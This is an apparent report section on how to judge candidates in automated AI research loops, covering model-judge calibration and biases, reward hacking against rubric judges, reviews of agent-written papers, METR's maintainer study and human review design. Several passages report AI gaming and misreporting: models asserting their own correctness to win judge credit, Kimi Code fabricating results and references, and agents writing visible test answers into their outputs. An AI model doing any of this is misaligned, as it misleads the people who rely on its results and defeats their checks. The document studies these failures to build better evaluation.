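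A team can't assume that a calibration will hold for a different set of candidates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, as a warning sign. J is the denominator of the correction, so any error in the numerator has a larger effect when J is small. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using one calibration for both models on these questions produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

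A research loop is especially exposed to this because its candidates change as it runs. Suppose the judge in the example becomes easier to fool and its specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5, while the share of good candidates stays at 67%. With the old calibration, the corrected rate would rise to 78%, and the team would see an improvement that hadn't happened. To avoid this, people need to label some recent candidates from time to time.

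### Position, length and self-preference

Judges can also make systematic errors unrelated to quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of model judges in five languages, found that they favoured whichever answer came first, in every language and on every criterion. When judges compared overall quality in both orders, they picked the first answer shown both times in 16.4% of cases and the second both times in 5.4%. Their choices were consistent in only 70.3% of cases. A loop that always showed the new candidate first would therefore accept too many changes. Running each comparison in both orders reveals this bias, and the loop can keep the current version when the two verdicts disagree.

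The preference for long answers varied more between judges. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. These models are old by late 2026, so a team should measure the bias of the judge it plans to use.

Self-preference is a particular concern when the same model writes and judges the candidates. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on tasks where a script could determine the right answer. They recorded how often judges wrongly predicted that a program would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake about its own programs as about those of unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

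The figure for GPT-5 makes it look like a worse judge than it was, because GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests overall. The figure may also be partly due to shared misunderstandings, since a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program could easily misunderstand it the same way when judging the program. Whatever the cause, the judge in a research loop is most likely to miss the agent's own mistakes.

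Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored one or used a rubric. On medical questions with more subjective rubrics, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Some judges, however, judged their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

The obvious precaution against self-preference is to use a judge from a different model family. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

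### Optimising against a judge

A judge's bias becomes dangerous when the agent can increase it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Asking the judge several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise but leaves the bias.

An answer can sometimes exploit this bias just by asserting that it is correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a model trained against a rubric judge had learned to write such assertions, and that the judge often gave it credit for them. When the researchers told the judge to ignore these claims and quote the passage that satisfied each content requirement, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. An agent in a research loop could do much the same by describing its method as robust and fully tested in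 a code comment.

Most of the evidence on optimising against judges comes from training language models, which usually involves far more steps than a research loop. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a judge's rubric score as the reward. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three leading models then checked the answers against the same rubrics, but did not influence the training.

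At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the rubric items that the training judge had just started to credit. With the weak judge, the share that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, inferred things that weren't in the answer, or accepted a related point in place of the right one.

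A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. After a model was trained against the stronger judge on medical questions, the three checking models preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. When they compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

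No people judged these answers, so the models may have been wrong when they judged without the rubric. But model judges often favor longer answers, and here they chose the shorter ones, which makes their verdict more believable. A code rubric that checks only for comments, error handling and tests would probably encourage the same kind of padding.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the problem during training. They also trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade it on separate medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain this divergence.

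The researchers tried to remedy this by leaving out a random 30–50% of the rubric's items at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any particular item. This reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 16.4 points from its peak with about half the items left out, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

### Reviewing papers written by agents

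Reviewing a research paper is a demanding test for a judge because it must decide whether the evidence supports the claims. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that carries out research and writes it up, and that includes an automated reviewer. It reports that this reviewer, using GPT-4o, matched conference decisions on 70% of 500 papers. The human figure, 73%, comes from an experiment in which separate committees reviewed the same papers.

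*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) compares a newer version of the automated reviewer with human reviewers. For papers from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the automated reviewer was right 69% of the time and people 66%. For later papers, which it couldn't have seen in training, both were right 66% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the automated reviewer predicts conference decisions about as well as a person does, but human reviewers often disagree with each other, so 66% is a low standard. The test also used ordinary conference submissions, whereas a research loop needs a judge that can assess papers written by agents.

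In May 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied AI-written papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They gave 13 computer science topics to three coding agents: Codex (running GPT-5.4), Kimi Code (K2.5) and Claude Code (Opus 4.6). For each topic, each agent made three attempts to come up with an idea, run experiments and write a paper. The agents received brief guidelines on what to produce but did the research on their own. They produced 117 papers, at about $9 each.

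The researchers had each paper reviewed in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer, read only the paper and scored it on the 0–10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Then all three agents reviewed every paper. They had read-only access to its code, logs and results, and looked up its references online. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand.

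Judged on the paper alone, Claude Code averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 that the same reviewer gave to a typical human submission to ICLR 2025. It also outscored FARS, a much more elaborate research system whose papers cost about $1,040 each.

But the Stanford reviewer was poor at distinguishing good papers from bad ones. Across 200 human submissions, human reviewers scored accepted papers an average of 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the Stanford reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. It doesn't make accept-or-reject decisions, so the researchers read its reviews and decided which amounted to acceptances. By that standard, it accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected. Its sensitivity was 0.76 and its specificity 0.48, which gives a J of 0.24.

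The same reviewer accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, a smaller share than it accepted of the papers ICLR had rejected. Putting these figures into the correction formula gives a true acceptance rate of −46%, which is impossible, so the calibration on human papers evidently doesn't apply to papers by agents. The average score was also misleading, since the reviews were much less favourable to Claude Code than to human authors.

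| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments don't match the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Scores dropped for all three agents when reviewers could see the code and logs, and Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared. The reviewing models and their instructions also differed, so these changes can't be attributed to file access alone. The agents also reviewed their own papers, which may have raised some scores.

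The manual inspection is stronger evidence, and it found three main kinds of failure. The most serious was fabricated results. Kimi Code, for instance, invented numbers and reported comparisons it had never run. However, this category also includes papers that gave the wrong value for a setting, and "false references" includes citations of real papers with incorrect details.

The most common failure overall was running experiments too small to support a conclusion, such as testing only one small dataset, one model or one seed. Codex rarely made anything up, but it often presented its work as a pilot study with little evidence. In the remaining kind of failure, agents left out comparisons or tests they had promised in their plans. Codex's average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it was run again on eight much faster GPUs.

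Zhang and colleagues themselves judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Stronger agents have appeared since, so the exact rates may have changed, but a reviewer that reads only the paper still cannot detect that a reported number is missing from the logs. Even the reviewers with access to the files were too generous, and gave credit for honestly reported negative results that human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes similar problems elsewhere, including automated reviewers that overrate papers written by language models, reward confident overclaiming and penalise statements that disclose risks.

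Loops that revise a paper to raise an automated reviewer's score can still improve the paper. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an agent revised 30 human-written papers in response to an AI reviewer, and their average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53. A Stanford AI reviewer that was not used in the revisions also gave later versions higher scores. The researchers take this as evidence that the papers improved, and it does count against the idea that the agent only exploited one reviewer's quirks. But the 6.53 is an average of each paper's best score, which probably includes some luck, and both AI reviewers may give higher scores for the same superficial changes.

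In *HLER* (2026), which automates economics research, such revisions raised the reviewer's average score from 4.8 to 6.3 over 12 runs. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and the credibility of the method by 1.4, but novelty by only 0.3. Rewriting can make a paper clearer, and extra checks can make it more convincing, but neither improves its underlying idea.

### Predicting which idea will work

A judge could also save computing by predicting results before anyone runs the experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of ideas from published papers. The judge read descriptions of two methods and predicted which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Each pair included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong.

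Without special training, leading models of the time did no better than chance. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding related papers was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On 45 pairs about language models, it got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is very uncertain. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60%.

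Researchers tend to publish methods that beat older ones, so Wen and colleagues checked whether the system had learned only that newer or more complicated methods usually win. Its accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and it had only a slight bias towards longer descriptions. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training. Some of these ideas were written by an AI system.

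*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller model. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. A version that also explained its reasoning was right 71.35% of the time.

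This level of accuracy is useful for deciding which experiments to run first, but much less useful for deciding which changes to keep. Mule and colleagues used only pairs whose scores were well apart, typically by one to three standard deviations of their leaderboard's scores, while candidates in a research loop often differ by a few thousandths of a bit per byte. Also, once the loop has run the experiment, the measured result is better evidence than a prediction.

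### Numbers that depend on a model's judgement

Some scores look like mechanical metrics but depend on a language model. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used an autoresearch loop to write statistical models that predict accurately and that a language model can easily understand. To measure how easy a statistical model was to understand, they gave GPT-4o a printed description of it and asked questions such as what the statistical model would predict for a given input. A script checked the answers, and the score was the share that GPT-4o got right.

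The coding agent could raise this score by printing the answers in the description, so the researchers instructed it not to "simply write the answers to the interpretability tests". The loop used 43 tests, and the researchers kept another 157 hidden. Several candidates, particularly from Codex at its highest effort setting, scored well on the 43 tests but much worse on the 157. When the researchers read the descriptions, they often found the answers to the visible tests in them.

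The score was still useful. With the suspicious candidates excluded, the results on the two sets of tests had a correlation of 0.65. Other agents' ratings improved by 8–73% when they used the best statistical models to analyse data, although GPT-4o also did the rating, by comparing their work with experts' analyses. The researchers suggest letting agents access the tests only through an interface that hides the questions and answers.

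Turnbull (2026), in *Prefer synthetic traffic over LLM-as-a-judge*, proposes another score of this kind for search engines. Turnbull has agents use the search page as customers would and counts what they click, instead of asking a model to grade the results. The clicks reflect the page's layout, which grades for individual results leave out. But each click is still based on a model's prediction of what a customer would want, so the team has to compare the clicks with those of real customers.

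A metric is mechanical if it applies fixed rules, whether or not its result is a number. Lean returns only pass or fail, but it is mechanical because it checks every proof by the same rules. The Stanford reviewer's score of 5.45 is not mechanical, because it comes from a model's opinion of a paper. Autoresearch's validation error also involves a language model, but it is mechanical because the model is the candidate being evaluated, and a fixed formula compares its predictions with real text.

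A team should keep the judge's version, prompt and settings fixed, because this makes its scores more repeatable. The verdict still depends on how a model interprets the candidate, though, and the agent can write the candidate to influence that interpretation, so a fixed judge is not a mechanical metric. Any score that depends on such a verdict needs to be calibrated against human judgments, just as a judge that answers in words does.

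## Using people as the judge

Calibrating a model judge against human labels makes sense only if the people are better judges than the model. People often know things the model doesn't. A project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into it, may know that a colleague is about to replace the module an agent has just improved, or that customers rely on an odd behavior that no test covers. They can also reject the goal of a change. If an agent makes a feature 5% faster, a maintainer can reply that nobody uses the feature and it should be removed.

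Human review is slow. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid expert researchers $50 for each review of a short paper, and a review took 52.5 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 15 working weeks to review the 700 changes from Karpathy's two-day run. Most code changes are quicker to read than a paper, but *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which follows agents' code after projects have accepted it, warns that human review "cannot indefinitely absorb a source no longer bound by human effort".

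Reviewers in a hurry also pay less attention. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, studied the 2014 reviews for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers who missed the deadline tended to write shorter reviews, give higher scores and report less confidence in them.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest.

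They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models wrote the patches, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the 31 that had failed only to check whether good patches were failing the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would ordinary contributions. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, and recorded their main objection, their confidence, the time spent and how close the patch was to acceptable. They saw different patches for the same task in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that repetition made them stricter or more lenient.

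The set-up differed from normal review in two ways. The usual automated checks don't run on old versions of a project, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, who had not been told to write any.

### Dividing by 68%

METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they seem to have disagreed with the original decisions mostly about finishing touches.

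A maintainer who turns down a third of the changes that the project has already accepted will make any agent look worse than it is. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of AI patches accepted}}{\text{share of merged human patches accepted}}$$

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%.

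This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for imperfect judges, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that all 47 human patches were good, that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the corrected figure in the example would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. If standards had risen since the projects merged the human patches, some rejections of those patches would have been correct, and the correction would overstate the agents' performance. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their own projects, which would make the correction understate it.

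The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

### Tests against maintainers

After the adjustment, the share of patches that passed the tests was on average 24.2 percentage points higher (standard error 2.7) than the share the maintainers accepted. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

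METR reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. These averages put the share nearer 40%. Without that allowance, the maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that a loop would have kept if it had kept every patch that passed.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, there is no way to tell whether pytest has higher standards or its reviewer was unusually strict.

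The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the problem properly, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed and still didn't work. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. A single acceptance rate wouldn't show these differences, and a style problem is usually much easier to fix than a patch that doesn't work.

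METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks. A valid patch had failed the tests on only one task (3.7%), and correcting for this barely changed the results. But METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. The check therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which found overly strict tests in about a tenth of the benchmark's tasks.

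The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn it reversed. A gap in percentage points would also tend to widen as test scores rise, even if maintainers kept accepting the same share of passing patches. If that share were 40%, a rise in the test score from 40% to 60% would widen the gap from 24 points to 36.

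METR doesn't conclude that the agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR also thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The study covers only part of one benchmark, with one agent set-up. The single attempt matters less for a research loop that keeps or discards each candidate as it stands, because that is the decision METR measured. A loop that returns candidates to the agent with comments should do better.

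### Newer models

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The closest thing to an update comes from benchmarks that apply maintainers' standards without having a maintainer read every patch. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers help write the tasks and grading criteria for one such benchmark, FrontierCode. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 40 hours of work on each of the 150 tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that covers correctness, style and the project's conventions. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would treat as a reason to reject it.

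Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had engineers write 100 tasks with similar must-pass conditions. The same two models led with 67.3% and 63.7%, but on 80 tasks no model earned full marks in all five of its runs.

Newer models still fail conditions that experienced developers consider essential. But these scores include partial credit, so they aren't acceptance rates, and Pigott chose tasks because current models found them hard. The benchmarks don't repeat METR's comparison, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

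### Larger tasks

The human patches in METR's March study changed about 17 lines on average. METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, used changes averaging over 500 lines. Its 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and had taken the developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge.

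| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, the patches that passed had nearly as many problems as those that failed. This makes sense because the developers' tests check what the code does, not whether it comes with documentation or tests of its own.

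With only four patches, zero acceptances is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 60%. The reviewers were not maintainers and knew that an agent had written the code. Both projects also have unusually high standards, so the same patches might have been acceptable elsewhere.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four patches that passed. That is a third of the time the original developers took, so a rejected patch could still save a lot of work. A loop that records only whether a patch was accepted would discard the rejected patch.

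### Two rejected papers

Research is harder to review than a patch because there may be no agreed test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then had the researchers who wrote the papers review the agents' work. These reviewers had already spent months on the questions. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

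The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use for each paper. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, first objected that it gave no reason to care. By the agent's own results, changing the weights worked no better than an existing method, and the paper described no use that required the new one. Africa also objected that the agent had hand-picked its five traits with no clear principle, and that it had trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to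 circular.

The second question was how to use the internal workings of a model that makes predictions from tables of data to detect when it has become less accurate on new data. The agent tried a few internal signals, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap", a kind of "proof by example". The paper offered a different detector instead, but it closely resembled published methods. The agent had also compared it with its own version of a rival method, although the original code was public.

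On the positive side, Africa and Nguyen both said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and Africa thought one minor result was potentially interesting.

AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections. Part of what the human reviewers added was a sense of which faults were fatal. The agents had sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it too described the traits as "hand-picked". But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

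The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. However, the reviewers' main objections are specific enough for an outside expert to check against the papers. A further run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had many of the same failings, including experiments too small to settle the question and no new contribution. Two questions are still very few, and the method is hard to scale because each review takes an expert days.

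### Ideas that looked better on paper

Expert reviewers can also be wrong, especially when they have to guess how an experiment will turn out. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from other researchers. To test whether those ideas led to better research, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea, 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from people. The researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

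| Average rating (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings, although the human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study therefore gives good evidence that the first ratings overstated the quality of the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better.

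Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the proposed methods would work. Reviewers who saw the results could tell that some methods had barely beaten a simple alternative, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that few had mentioned before. Novelty scores also fell by a full point, even though a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps the first reviewers had partly rated how impressive the proposals sounded.

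Some of the drop could have come from changes the researchers made during the study. Six of the AI ideas had called for human evaluation, which was too expensive, so the researchers used automatic evaluation instead. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the model that proposed them is now old, so the size of the drop may not apply to today's agents.

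In most cases, the first ratings were only weakly related to the final ones. People's opinions of an untested proposal, like a model's predictions, are therefore best used to decide what to try first.

### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewers can still disagree after seeing the results. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees judge about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

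| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 51% |

The 23% figure slightly understates how often the 2021 committees disagreed, because it includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%. Some disagreement is harmless, since many papers are borderline, but in 24 cases each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

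Being more selective made the choice more arbitrary. The 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, about 3% of the total, and only three papers were on both lists. A similar share of the changes in Karpathy's two-day run, about 3%, were worth keeping. The comparison is loose because picking highlights is partly a matter of taste, but a loop that relied on one reviewer to pick the best few candidates could easily have the same problem.

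Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts: the paper's quality as all the reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed differences in strictness, quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation. If personal opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers would raise quality's share to 75%, and the two committees' average scores would have a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, so adding reviewers helped less than it would have if their opinions were independent.

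Cortes and Lawrence also followed the papers for seven years. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with later citations, but among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's value. Still, if the finding carries over to research loops, it is encouraging, because rejecting bad changes matters more there than finding every good one.

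Agreement between reviewers does not prove that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers based on the number of references, but their decisions would still be wrong.

### Running a human review

A team can check how reliable its reviewers are, and the first step is to hide who or what wrote each candidate change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether they would accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed the automated checks. For routine code cleanup, 86.2% were willing when a person had written the change and 73.6% when an AI had. For added tests, the figures were 79.5% and 61.5%. Being more cautious about AI-written changes may be sensible if they are worse on average, but a team trying to measure their quality needs verdicts that aren't influenced by that expectation. Reviewers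 may still guess the source from the style, so it helps to ask for their guess after they have decided.

The second step is to mix in changes whose quality the team already knows. METR used only good ones, which show how often reviewers reject acceptable work. Adding some with deliberate faults shows how often they accept bad work. The good changes should come from projects the reviewers don't know, so that reviewers can't recognise the changes. A team with time for 100 reviews might spend 60 on new candidates, 15 on known-good changes, 10 on faulty ones and 15 on second opinions. Fifteen known-good changes give an acceptance rate accurate only to within about 24 percentage points, so the team should combine results from several batches.

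Reviewers should also give separate reasons for rejection. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), open-source maintainers gave no comment when closing most of the contributions they had labelled as low-quality AI output. Sometimes the only stated reason was that the code looked AI-written. Neither an agent nor the team can learn anything from such rejections. METR's three reasons are a good start, and a fourth could cover changes that work but aren't worth having. If reviewers also estimated the repair time, the team could identify rejected changes that are worth fixing.

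Two people should review a sample of the candidates independently, then compare their verdicts. If they often disagree, the team may need clearer standards, or a second reviewer for every candidate it is about to keep. Suppose each reviewer accepts 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, and 3% of candidates are real improvements. With one reviewer, 17% of the accepted changes are real improvements. If two reviewers must both accept, and their mistakes are independent, the share rises to 59%, but the team keeps 46% of the good changes instead of 68%. The share will be lower than 59% if the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

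Finally, the team should record how long each review takes. These times show how many candidates the reviewers can handle in a week, and therefore how many the loop should send them. They can also reveal that a reviewer has become less attentive. If someone who used to spend 20 minutes on a change now spends five, and has started to accept the changes with deliberate faults, the team should send that person fewer candidates.

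## Combining scores, model judges and people

A script, a model judge and a person tend to miss different mistakes, so a team can use all three. The script removes most of the candidates, and people review the few that remain.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent makes 700 proposals, of which 21 would serve the intended goal. The loop runs every proposal once, and 60 beat the incumbent by a modest margin. It then reruns each of those 60 three times with new seeds, and 25 still look better. The loop provisionally accepts those 25 so that the agent can keep working.

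Once the agent has made all its proposals, a separate process scores the 25 changes on held-out data and drops five whose gains disappear. A model judge reads the code and logs for the other 20 and lists anything suspicious, such as stored answers, deleted features or a changed seed. The judge can't reject a change, so a person reads each one with the judge's notes and decides whether to keep it.

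| Stage | Candidates left | Real improvements among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| One scored run | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Repeated runs | 25 | 17 | 68% |
| Held-out check | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| A person, with the judge's notes | 16 | 15 | 94% |

At 20 minutes per change, the person spends 6 hours and 40 minutes on the last 20. Reading all 700 would take 233 hours.

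Repeated runs remove changes that scored well by luck, the held-out check removes overfitted ones, and reading the code can reveal damage that the score doesn't measure, such as a deleted feature.

The held-out check comes after the last proposal so that its results can't guide the agent. A second batch that builds on the surviving version needs fresh held-out data.

The team also has to test the surviving changes together, because the agent built some of them on top of changes that are now gone. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar check. Its agent writes rules for its own future behavior, and the system regularly retests all the accepted rules together, because rules that pass separately can interfere with each other.

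### Choosing the order of the checks

If a candidate must pass every check, the order mostly affects the cost. Suppose check A costs *c*_A per candidate and rejects a share *r*_A of them, check B has cost *c*_B and rejection rate *r*_B, and their verdicts are independent. Running A first costs *c*_A + (1 − *r*_A)*c*_B per candidate, and running B first costs *c*_B + (1 − *r*_B)*c*_A. Running A first is therefore cheaper when:

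$$\frac{c_A}{r_A} < \frac{c_B}{r_B}$$

Each side is the cost of one rejection. In the example, a five-minute run rejects 91% of candidates, so each rejection takes about 5.5 minutes of machine time. A person who rejected 97% of the proposals would spend nearly 21 minutes on each rejection, and an hour of expert time usually costs far more than an hour of GPU time.

By this rule, the model judge could sometimes go first, since it can read a short code change in less time than a training run takes. But it would then have no logs or results to examine, and it might discard an odd-looking idea that works. It also makes sense to run the held-out check late, since checking 25 candidates uses up the data more slowly than checking 700.

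### Auditing the rejected changes

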